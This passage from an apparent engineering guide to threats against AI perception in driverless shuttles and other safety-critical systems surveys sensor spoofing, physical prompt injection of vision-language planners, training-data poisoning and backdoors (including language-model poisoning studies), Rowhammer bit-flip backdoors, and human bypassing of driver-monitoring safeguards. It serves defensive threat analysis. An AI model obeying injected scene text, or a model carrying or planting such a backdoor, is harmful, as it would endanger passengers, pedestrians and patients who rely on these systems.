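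The team also made a vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system, crash into a mock car. Sato and colleagues explain on their project page that they ran this test at 5 km/h on a private road to avoid damage. So they demonstrated the high speed and the full sequence leading to a collision in separate experiments.

Many vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, for all three of the popular positioning methods it tested on real vehicles. Such attacks used to work poorly in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame that limit in *D-SLAMSpoof*, but they also found that the vehicle's own motion sensors can reveal the false position. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*,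 studied altering a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light.

The shuttle has no radar, but if its manufacturer adds one as a backup, the shuttle will be exposed to more attacks. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a rogue radar to make another radar register a vehicle braking hard or speeding up. The false distance and speed were consistent with each other, so the attack would have passed a check for physically possible motion. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes attacks that add several moving phantoms at chosen angles and remove real objects from the radar's readings. Jamming is cruder and, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), doesn't require detailed knowledge of the radar.

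### Altered medical scans

An attacker can alter a hospital scan after the sensor has captured it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used a generative model to add or remove signs of lung cancer in three-dimensional CT scans. The altered scans deceived three expert radiologists and a state-of-the-art AI. The team also intercepted and changed scans on a working hospital's network during a covert penetration test, a trial break-in to look for weaknesses.

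Radiologists may not catch the AI's mistakes here, because they read the same false scan. The AI may even be working correctly, since it reports the tumour the scan shows. Making the model more robust would not help, because the weakness lies between the scanner and the reader. Under the division of work described earlier, this threat belongs to the security team, because the attacker has to get through a network the hospital controls.

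### Text that a machine treats as an instruction

Some newer robots and vehicles plan with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can write a plan of action. Because the model can read words in the scene, those words may influence it as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested misleading signs on models for landing drones, driving cars and following objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies the same weakness in robot arms, where an attacker leaves written notes in the arm's workspace without touching the robot's software or network.

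A vehicle can't ignore all text, because some of it is there for safety. In one of the driving scenes in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model turned right because of an advertisement it should have ignored. In another, it was instructed to drive forward and did so past a "Road Closed" sign it should have obeyed. Part of the paper's proposed remedy is to compare text with the rest of the scene and, for example, reject a sign that marks a rooftop as a safe landing site when people are standing on it.

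The shuttle's rule-based planner receives only a list of objects, so it cannot treat a note taped to a lamp post as a command. That would change if the manufacturer replaced the planner with a vision-language model.

### When a model error becomes a system error

Many of the success rates above measure how often a model gave a wrong output, not what the vehicle did as a result. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop sign detection also change how a vehicle drives. They printed stop signs carrying the strongest published attacks, filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often four detectors found the signs. They then used those detection rates in a simulated vehicle with a complete driving system. No attack made the vehicle run the stop sign in ten runs at each of three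 speeds from 25 to 35 mph, even though one attack had a 71% success rate against its detector.

That 71% is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 m, the detector couldn't find the clean sign either, so the average includes failures that the attack didn't cause. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

**Tracking** removed much of the attacks' remaining effect. A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and keeps that object for a while after the detector loses it. Apollo's settings start a track after four detections in a row and delete it after six misses in a row. Another published setting allows 40 misses. At ten frames a second, six misses take 0.6 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 3.3 m, and 40 misses take 4 seconds, or about 22 m. Suppose the shuttle detects the stop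 sign at 20 m and a sticker hides it from then on. The tracker would drop the sign well before the shuttle has to brake if it allows six misses, but would keep it all the way to the crossing if it allows 40.

Wang and colleagues (2023) then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where the vehicle still has room to stop. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. Against one detector, the redesigned attack caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster vehicle has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

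This helps a slow shuttle, which needs only about 8 m to stop, because an attacker would have to hide the sign until the shuttle was that close. Between 5 and 10 m, the redesigned attacks hid the sign in between none and two-thirds of frames, depending on the detector. But the experiments didn't include speeds as low as 20 km/h, so the manufacturer would have to test the attacks at that speed.

The stop-sign result also doesn't carry over to pedestrians, the more dangerous case, where a published attack can cause harm in a full system. Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the simulation with an existing attack, a printed shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. The original shirt led to collisions with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%.

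**Sign memory** works like tracking but lasts longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues found it in commercial cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They tested three published attacks, applied to stop signs and speed limit signs, on four recent models from popular US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In the other two, both involving stop-sign recognition in the same car, they worked in all three trials. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system, but that is weak evidence that attacks would work on other cars.

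To look for an explanation, the team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the approach to a sign contains *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store what it detects, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability *p*. Hiding a real sign requires success in every period, which has probability *pᵐ*, while planting a false one requires success in at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time.

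These formulas treat the periods as independent. A sticker that fools a detector in one second may well fool it in the next, so the formulas probably overstate how hard hiding is. Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled twice had it. The tests were also run at 5 mph in bright sunshine, and they recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car stopped.

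Planning and control software can also keep a model's error from affecting the vehicle's path. Wong and colleagues attacked three driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patches meant to stop the vehicle worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it out of its lane changed the model's intended direction, but two of the programs kept the vehicle on course. Both had rules that compared the intended direction with the GPS route. When the researchers switched off those rules, the same patch pushed the vehicle out of its lane in one program, but the ordinary steering controller in the other still smoothed the error away.

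The stopping attacks probably succeeded because nothing in those programs flagged unnecessary stops. Designers tend to regard stopping as the safe response, which lets an attacker cause rear-end collisions or strand passengers, and the shuttle has the same weakness.

An error also has to last long enough to change what the car does. In simulations in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a single pedestrian whose shirt resembled a stop sign never stopped the car, even though the model detected extra stop signs. Two pedestrians who each wore half the pattern stopped it in 5 of 10 runs when they walked along with the car, but never when they stood still. The experiment supports the attack itself less well than the point about duration, because the plain picture of a red flower used as the disguise also stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and with so few runs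 the difference could be chance.

Other attacks get past all these layers. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes patches that look like dirt on the road and mislead a commercial lane-centring system. Their design accounts for how each steering error changes the camera's next view. In simulation, they caused collisions in every run of some scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking. Lane position changes continuously, so a vehicle can't protect itself by storing an earlier reading, as it could with a sign.

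Newer driving systems may give attackers fewer layers to get past, because a single model turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on several such planners. On one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the vehicle off the road or the wrong way. Across many drives, they lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3%, although changing its digital images directly did far more damage. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers attacks that a test counting only crashes would miss, in which the attacker leads a vehicle along a chosen route while it appears to drive normally.

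The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives engineers a useful way to record these attacks. It describes each attack as a chain of steps from sensor to accident, with the condition each step requires. If a condition isn't met, the chain stops at that step. For example, for a lidar attack that hides an object to cause an accident, the vehicle has to rely mainly on lidar, and the attack has to continue almost without a break while the object is close.

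### Questions to ask about each sensor

An engineer can work through the following questions for the shuttle's camera, then its lidar, and then any sensor the manufacturer adds.

- **What can a stranger put in front of it, and does the stranger have to stay?** A sticker or a shaped object works unattended. A laser attack needs someone's equipment running nearby at the right moment. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) classifies attacks partly by this difference.
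- **At what distances does an error matter?** For the shuttle and its stop sign, these are the last few metres before the 8 m stopping point. A success rate averaged over 45 m says very little about them.
- **How long does the error have to last?** The answer depends on the tracker's settings and on any sign memory. The engineer should work it out separately for hiding a real object and for faking one.
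- **What would contradict the sensor, and which source wins?** A map of the campus's stop signs helps only if the planner believes the map when the camera reports nothing.
- **Which protective functions use the same sensor?** For the shuttle's lidar, the answer includes the emergency-braking channel.
- **Can anyone change the data between the sensor and the model?** If so, a perfect sensor and a perfect model can still produce a false result, as with the CT scans.
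- **How much does the attacker have to know?** Some attacks need the exact weights, and others work with a public substitute. An attack that failed against one version of the detector may succeed against the next, so this answer needs checking after every update.

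## Finding attacks that change the model: data, weights, hardware and updates

An attacker who can change the detector, before it reaches the shuttle or while it runs there, can choose in advance what will fool it, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to fool a detector that nobody has tampered with. The table covers the stages from data collection to use in the vehicle. The last row doesn't apply to the shuttle, which doesn't learn in service.

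| Stage | Who has access | What they could alter | What would show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Recording crews, owners of websites that supply pictures, people along the route | Pictures and scans | Very little, since each picture can look ordinary |
| Labelling | Employees and contractors | Boxes and labels | Wrong labels, if someone rechecks those pictures |
| Training | Developers, the cloud provider, anyone who gets into their accounts | The data, the training program or the weights | Perhaps an entry in a log, but often no loss of accuracy |
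| Using a pretrained model | Its publisher and the site that hosts it | Weights, or program code inside the file | Nothing in an accuracy test |
| Releasing an update | Staff and computers that build and send it | The whole detector | A mismatch with the release record, unless the change came before the release |
| Running on the vehicle | Any other program on the same computer | Single bits of the weights in memory | Odd behaviour until a restart, while the stored file stays correct |
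| Learning in service | Every device or person that supplies new data | Later versions of the weights | A gradual change in behaviour |

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, attackers who poison training data aim either to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on particular inputs. The first kind of attack shows up in ordinary testing as lower accuracy. An attack that spoils only the pictures of stop signs is harder to catch, because those pictures make up a small part of the test data.

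Other attackers want a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the review's example, a model reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100 but reads every ordinary sign correctly. To plant this backdoor, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow notes to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. Without any fault in the training program, the model can then match all the labels by treating the note as the deciding feature.

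Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of ordinary test pictures, a share *q* of the test pictures contain the trigger, and the trigger works with probability *s*. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*(1 − *s*).

If *a* is 95%, *s* is 99% and one test picture in 10,000 contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is 94.99%. No tester would notice a drop of a hundredth of a percentage point. Testers could expose the backdoor by putting the trigger in the test pictures, but they don't know what the trigger is and can't find it by reading the weights.

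Researchers have used everyday things as backdoor triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, which the attacker photographs from several angles so that the backdoor works at different distances and positions. *MOBA* (2025) uses a "Baby on Board" sign against lidar-based detection. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses patches of mud and a traffic cone, and the cone caused lane detection to fail in four real driving scenes. A common object such as a cone may set off the backdoor without anyone placing it, but it is also more likely to turn up in the test data.

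### How little corrupted data is enough

The largest measurements come from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the start of a genuine text, a trigger phrase and several hundred words' worth of gibberish.

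Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Developers therefore can't count on a bigger dataset to prevent the attack. One likely reason the same number of documents works on larger models is that they learn more from each example.

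Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack without a trigger in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, but they matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models. Such a model can injure a patient only if someone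 acts on its answer, so the hazard depends on who reads the answer and what they check. The 0.001% figure is not a safe limit for other datasets, because the result with 250 documents suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

### How far this applies to cameras and lidar

The closest parallel in vision is a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions from the web. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that three poisoned samples among 3 million made such a model give one chosen picture a chosen wrong label 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, the attack worked 20% of the time. The poisoned share was one in a million in both cases, so we can't tell from these two results alone whether the number or the share matters. A backdoor that works on any picture with the trigger took a larger share, 0.01%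 of the data.

Corrupting that much web data can be cheap. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the picture there after the list's compilers have looked at it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), someone could poison 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset this way for roughly $60. That is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures.

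Object detectors seem harder to backdoor through data alone. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of detector on traffic signs, with a blue square as the trigger. In one data-only attack, they deleted the labelled boxes around signs carrying the square to teach the detector to overlook them. One detector then missed these signs in 94% of cases, but another did so in only 4%. On photographs of real signs with real squares, these rates fell to 70% and less than 1%. Poisoning more of the data either didn't help or made the detector noticeably worse at its normal work.

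The attack became reliable when the attacker also controlled the training program. Dunnett and colleagues added a training penalty for confidently recognising a sign with a blue square. The detectors then missed these signs in 93–98% of digital tests and 60–85% of tests on photographs of real signs, depending on the detector.

They also tested attacks meant to make a detector report one kind of sign as another, and found that earlier studies had counted some failures as successes. On the photographs, one detector with a data-only backdoor reported the false sign 94% of the time but still reported the true sign 99% of the time. The shuttle's planner would receive both, and would stop if its rule is to stop whenever the list contains a stop sign.

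Robots that learn from demonstrations show a similar pattern. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5 of the 500 demonstrations used to train a simulated robot arm. When the trigger object was in view, the arm carried out the attacker's whole task 86.4% of the time, for example by moving a cup instead of the bowl it was told to move. It still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, against a published 97.6% for an unpoisoned model. But the team also optimised the trigger's appearance and trained the model with a special procedure. Two earlier methods that mixed the same share of poison into ordinary training succeeded only 7.6% and 14.8% of the time.

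Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer has 200,000 labelled pictures. One dishonest labeller could probably alter 250 of them unnoticed. But the lidar attack in *MOBA* poisoned 15% of the data, which here would mean 30,000 pictures, and the strongest attack on traffic signs used 50%. A threat analysis for the shuttle therefore shouldn't use the figure of 250 as if researchers had measured it on detectors. The evidence suggests that control of the training process is the greater danger.

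### Outsourced training and pretrained models

Researchers disagree about how often an attacker could get that control. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, consider it impractical in many real cases because companies protect their training facilities and can inspect data and models before use. Dunnett and colleagues consider it realistic because many developers rent cloud computers, hire outside training services or start from weights that someone else published. The two arguments describe different kinds of companies. A manufacturer that trains from scratch on its own computers mainly has to worry about insiders and intruders, but few developers of camera software train from scratch.

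More often, they download a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from a large dataset, and continue training it on their own pictures, so they depend on data they never saw. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in a public dataset of about 3 million pictures, and a popular open-source model had learned it. Chance regularities in web data can apparently have the same effect as an attack.

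An attacker can also edit a trained model's weights directly, without any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false medical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, while preserving its performance on other medical tasks. The attacker could then upload the altered model to a download site under a name similar to the original's.

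Further training on the shuttle's own pictures may not remove a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and in most cases the trigger still made more than 40% of signs disappear. The test shows that brief retraining can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that one would survive normal development, in which a manufacturer would use far more pictures.

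Loading a model file can also be dangerous. Many developers have shared models in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. Loading a pickle file can run a program chosen by whoever made it, and Python's documentation warns users to load only files they trust. The program could steal passwords or change other models on the same computer, even if the weights in the file are good. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of their layout. This prevents the attack but doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

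### Changing a weight by disturbing memory

While the detector runs, its weights sit in memory chips that store each bit as an electrical charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes it many times a second. Reading one row of memory slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows many thousands of times between refreshes, which can disturb a neighbouring row enough to flip bits in it. The program never writes to the memory it changes, so the usual rules about which program may write where don't stop it.

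The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

A weight of 0.75 has a sign bit of 0, exponent bits of 01111110 (126) and a fraction of 0.5, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5 = 0.75.

- If the last exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 127 and the weight doubles to 1.5.
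- If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷ × 1.5, which is more than 2.5 × 10³⁸.
- If the second bit of the fraction flips, the weight becomes 0.875, which would rarely matter.

Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. A neural network adds up many weighted inputs, and one term of that size dominates the sum.

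Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models. They tested five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. Flipping the first exponent bit of a single weight cut the models' accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less, while flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. The team allowed 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight were usually enough.

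The attack worked only if the attacker's program shared the graphics card with the victim's, the card's error correction was off, and the memory manager gave recently freed memory straight to the next program. The team saw no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

Error correction no longer prevents this attack. It repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a more intense way to disturb the memory, which caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the 2025 attack. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. The team also used the flips to gain full control of the computer. On a vehicle, the card failures alone would matter, because the detector would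 stop reporting objects while the vehicle was moving.

A flip can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy. The method in Li, Meng and colleagues has three steps:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the model and picks a weight in its last layer that one flip would raise moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5.
2. The attacker computes a trigger pattern that makes the input to that weight very large, say 10 instead of the usual 0.1.
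3. The attacker flips the bit in the running model and shows it the trigger.

On an ordinary picture, the flip changes this term from 0.075 to 0.15, which is too little to alter most answers. With the trigger, the term is 15 and determines the answer. Across four sets of pictures, including traffic signs, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06%. The attacker needs the exact weights, a few normal pictures and a program running on the same machine, but no access to training. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the idea to models that store weights as small whole numbers, which is common on devices with little memory.

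Checking the weights would not catch every attack of this kind. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in the program code that runs the model. Defences that monitor only the model miss this change.

To flip bits in the shuttle's model, an attacker would first have to get a program onto its computer, which runs only the manufacturer's software. An attacker who managed that could probably send false object lists directly to the planner with much less effort. Bit flips are a more realistic threat where strangers share a machine, such as a rented cloud computer that reads a hospital's scans or trains the shuttle's next detector. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that a flip near the end of training would become a permanent part of the saved model.

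### Updates and learning in service

An update can replace every weight on every shuttle in one night. The simplest attack is to send the shuttles a forged update, which they should reject if the manufacturer signs its releases. An attacker who gets into the manufacturer's build computers can do more, because the manufacturer then signs the altered detector and each shuttle accepts it as genuine. This happened to ordinary software in 2020, when the network-management company SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers signed updates containing an intruder's code. An attacker might also resend an old, genuine version of the detector that has a known weakness. This works if the shuttle checks who signed the update but not how old it is.

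*CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoning during operation among the threats to systems that learn from their users while in service. In federated learning, for example, each device trains on its own data and sends only its proposed changes in the weights to a central server. Suppose 20 vehicles take part and the server adds the average of their proposals to the shared model. An attacker who controls one vehicle can send 20 times the change they want, and after averaging, the full change reaches every vehicle. Limiting the size of each proposal would slow the attacker down.

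The shuttle's manufacturer may also use recordings from the campus to train the next version of the detector, which an attacker could try to exploit. Dunnett and colleagues retested an attack that places triggers in the empty background of training pictures, so that the detector learns to treat the trigger as background and later overlooks objects that carry it. When the triggers varied in size, between 55% and 80% of marked objects went undetected, depending on the detector. Rechecking the labels would not reveal this attack, because they are all correct. The researchers edited the pictures digitally, so their experiment doesn't show whether leaving marked objects along the shuttle's route would have the same effect.

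### Demonstrations and real incidents

None of these studies documents a real attack in which someone poisoned or backdoored the AI component of a safety-critical product in service, or flipped bits in it. The attacks on AI were all demonstrations by researchers, some of them on real robots, photographed signs or commercial graphics cards. The backdoor in the public image model was real but accidental, and it wasn't in a safety-critical product. The SolarWinds attack was also real, but it didn't target an AI component.

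The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. If the shuttle failed to report a pedestrian carrying a mug, investigators would probably record the failure as an ordinary detection error unless someone thought to retest the detector with the mug.

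## Finding misuse and obstruction by users, bystanders and insiders

A bored operator, a protester with a traffic cone or a resentful contractor can make a vehicle dangerous without knowing anything about machine learning. Engineers should consider these people's motives when estimating who will interfere, how often, and what might make them stop.

### Convenience

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In 2018 the car checked this by sensing hands on the steering wheel. The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 weight that clipped to the wheel, made the sensor register hands that weren't there. Electrek reported that YouTubers and bloggers promoted it and that it became "somewhat popular".

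That June, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter giving it ten days to certify that it had stopped selling the device in the United States (NHTSA, 2018). The agency could do this because it regulates accessories like this one as motor vehicle equipment.

Later investigations focused on the car. By June 2022, NHTSA had evidence that drivers in most of the Autopilot crashes under review had complied with the car's alerts, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. Apparently, a driver could satisfy the check without paying attention, even without using a weight. In 2023 NHTSA also questioned Tesla about a possible settings change that would let owners drive for long periods without being prompted to touch the wheel.

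On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles. It wrote in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", so the defect was that drivers could misuse the system too easily. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, after reviewing 956 crashes. NHTSA concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

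NHTSA immediately began checking whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) attributed at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall partly to foreseeable misuse, and listed 20 further crashes that raised doubts about the fix. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found that the update had not changed when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so missing updates can explain very little of any remaining misuse. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

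Drivers still get around the checks. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television while Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, drives. In September 2026 a congressman cited 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards against blocked cameras, sunglasses and hats, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). If a learned model interprets the cabin camera's pictures, a driver who wears sunglasses to fool it is carrying out a simple evasion attack. The videos can't show how common this is, because few people film themselves breaking the law.

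Factory workers bypass guards for similar reasons. The operator of the blade machine described earlier might clean the blade many times a day and tape down the cover switch to avoid waiting for each restart. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers at least sometimes bypassed about a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines.

A learned safeguard can add to the temptation to bypass protection by stopping a machine when no one is in danger. Suppose a camera system stops a robot arm whenever it detects a person, and it mistakes a shadow for a person 20 times a shift. If each restart takes two minutes, the line loses 40 minutes a shift, and sooner or later someone will switch the camera system off. An attacker could deliberately cause false stops until the staff disable the system.

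Some patients modify their medical devices to get better treatment. People with type 1 diabetes began writing programs that read a glucose sensor and automatically control an insulin pump before any manufacturer sold such a system. Many early versions relied on older pumps that accepted radio commands from equipment the manufacturer hadn't approved. In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised combinations of devices after a patient received an insulin overdose. A month later, Medtronic recalled some of its older pumps because a stranger nearby could also send them commands.

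The patients relied on the same weakness that an attacker would use, so fixing it would also have taken away a treatment they had chosen. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a program based on one that patients had built. These programs mostly use hand-written rules, but a learned dosing program would create the same conflict.

### Protest

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel showed that a traffic cone placed on the bonnet would stop a driverless taxi. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes the campaign against the two companies, which wanted to expand their services. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night as they stopped three cars. One protester said the group wanted regulators to listen to the people affected, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use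 orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, while Waymo called the protests "vandalism". The organisers weren't sure their protest was legal, and spoke only anonymously in a report carried by KQED.

A car that stops because there is a cone on its bonnet is behaving sensibly. The protest works even when the car detects the cone correctly, so a more accurate detector would only make the protest more reliable. The danger is that the stopped car may then block something such as a fire engine. California will penalise companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

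The motive isn't always clear. When a crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024, Fortune (2024) couldn't determine whether the crowd disliked driverless cars or a celebration had got out of hand.

### Profit

The seller of the Autopilot Buddy made money from other people's wish for convenience. Such sellers matter to engineers because they can turn one owner's trick into a product that thousands of people use.

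A rival might also profit from stopping a vehicle. Since September 2026, a man in Denver has repeatedly pulled his car in front of Waymo taxis, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the police count about 30 incidents. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competing ride service, which suggests a motive but doesn't establish one. In November the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had done no damage, although Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that the law will deter people from obstructing its vehicles.

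### Harm

Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco with a passenger in the front seat. For about ten minutes, while they shattered the windscreen, he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the police classified the incident as "malicious mischief". The year before, prosecutors had charged a man with felony vandalism over four other attacks on the company's cars. A safety engineer would care most that the passenger was trapped, whether or not the attackers meant to hurt him.

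Insiders can do more damage with less effort, because they know the system and may have legitimate access to it. In early 2000, a former employee of the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, began sending radio commands to the pumping stations after the council turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. Staff at first looked for faulty equipment. The controls contained no AI, and he no longer had permission to use them, but he still had the knowledge and the equipment. A current employee is harder to catch, because each harmful command may be one the employee is allowed to give.

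### How an override becomes foreseeable

Using a steering-wheel weight fits two categories that engineers treat as opposites. It is feature abuse because the driver deliberately defeats a safeguard, and foreseeable misuse because the maker can expect bored drivers to do it. The 2019 version of ISO 21448, since withdrawn, made it easier to classify the weight as feature abuse, because it applied that term to any "intentional alteration to the system operation". ISO now applies the term to deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, and neither definition mentions how many people do it.

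A maker has more reason to expect a misuse as more people take it up, even though each driver does the same thing. When the first owner hung a weight on the wheel, Tesla could reasonably have called it one person's abuse. Once a company was advertising a weight for $199, any maker that followed its own customers' forums would have known about the trick. After NHTSA's letter in June 2018, no maker of a similar system could call it unforeseeable.

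Even a rare override can matter. If one owner in 1,000 defeated the attention check in a fleet of 2 million cars, 2,000 cars would be on the road without an attentive driver. To list the override as a hazard, an engineer needs good evidence that people do it and that someone could be badly hurt, but not an exact rate. When an act fits both "foreseeable misuse" and "feature abuse", the engineer should treat it as foreseeable misuse, because calling it feature abuse takes it out of the safety analysis.

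### Whether the maker should design for it

Makers have a serious argument that the person who overrides a safeguard is responsible. Tesla tells customers that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers, and someone who buys a weight to silence a warning knows what the warning is for. No design can stop a determined owner with tools. Stricter checks also annoy drivers who comply, and may push some of them to defeat the system too.

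Early reports can also wrongly blame the machine. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas in 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

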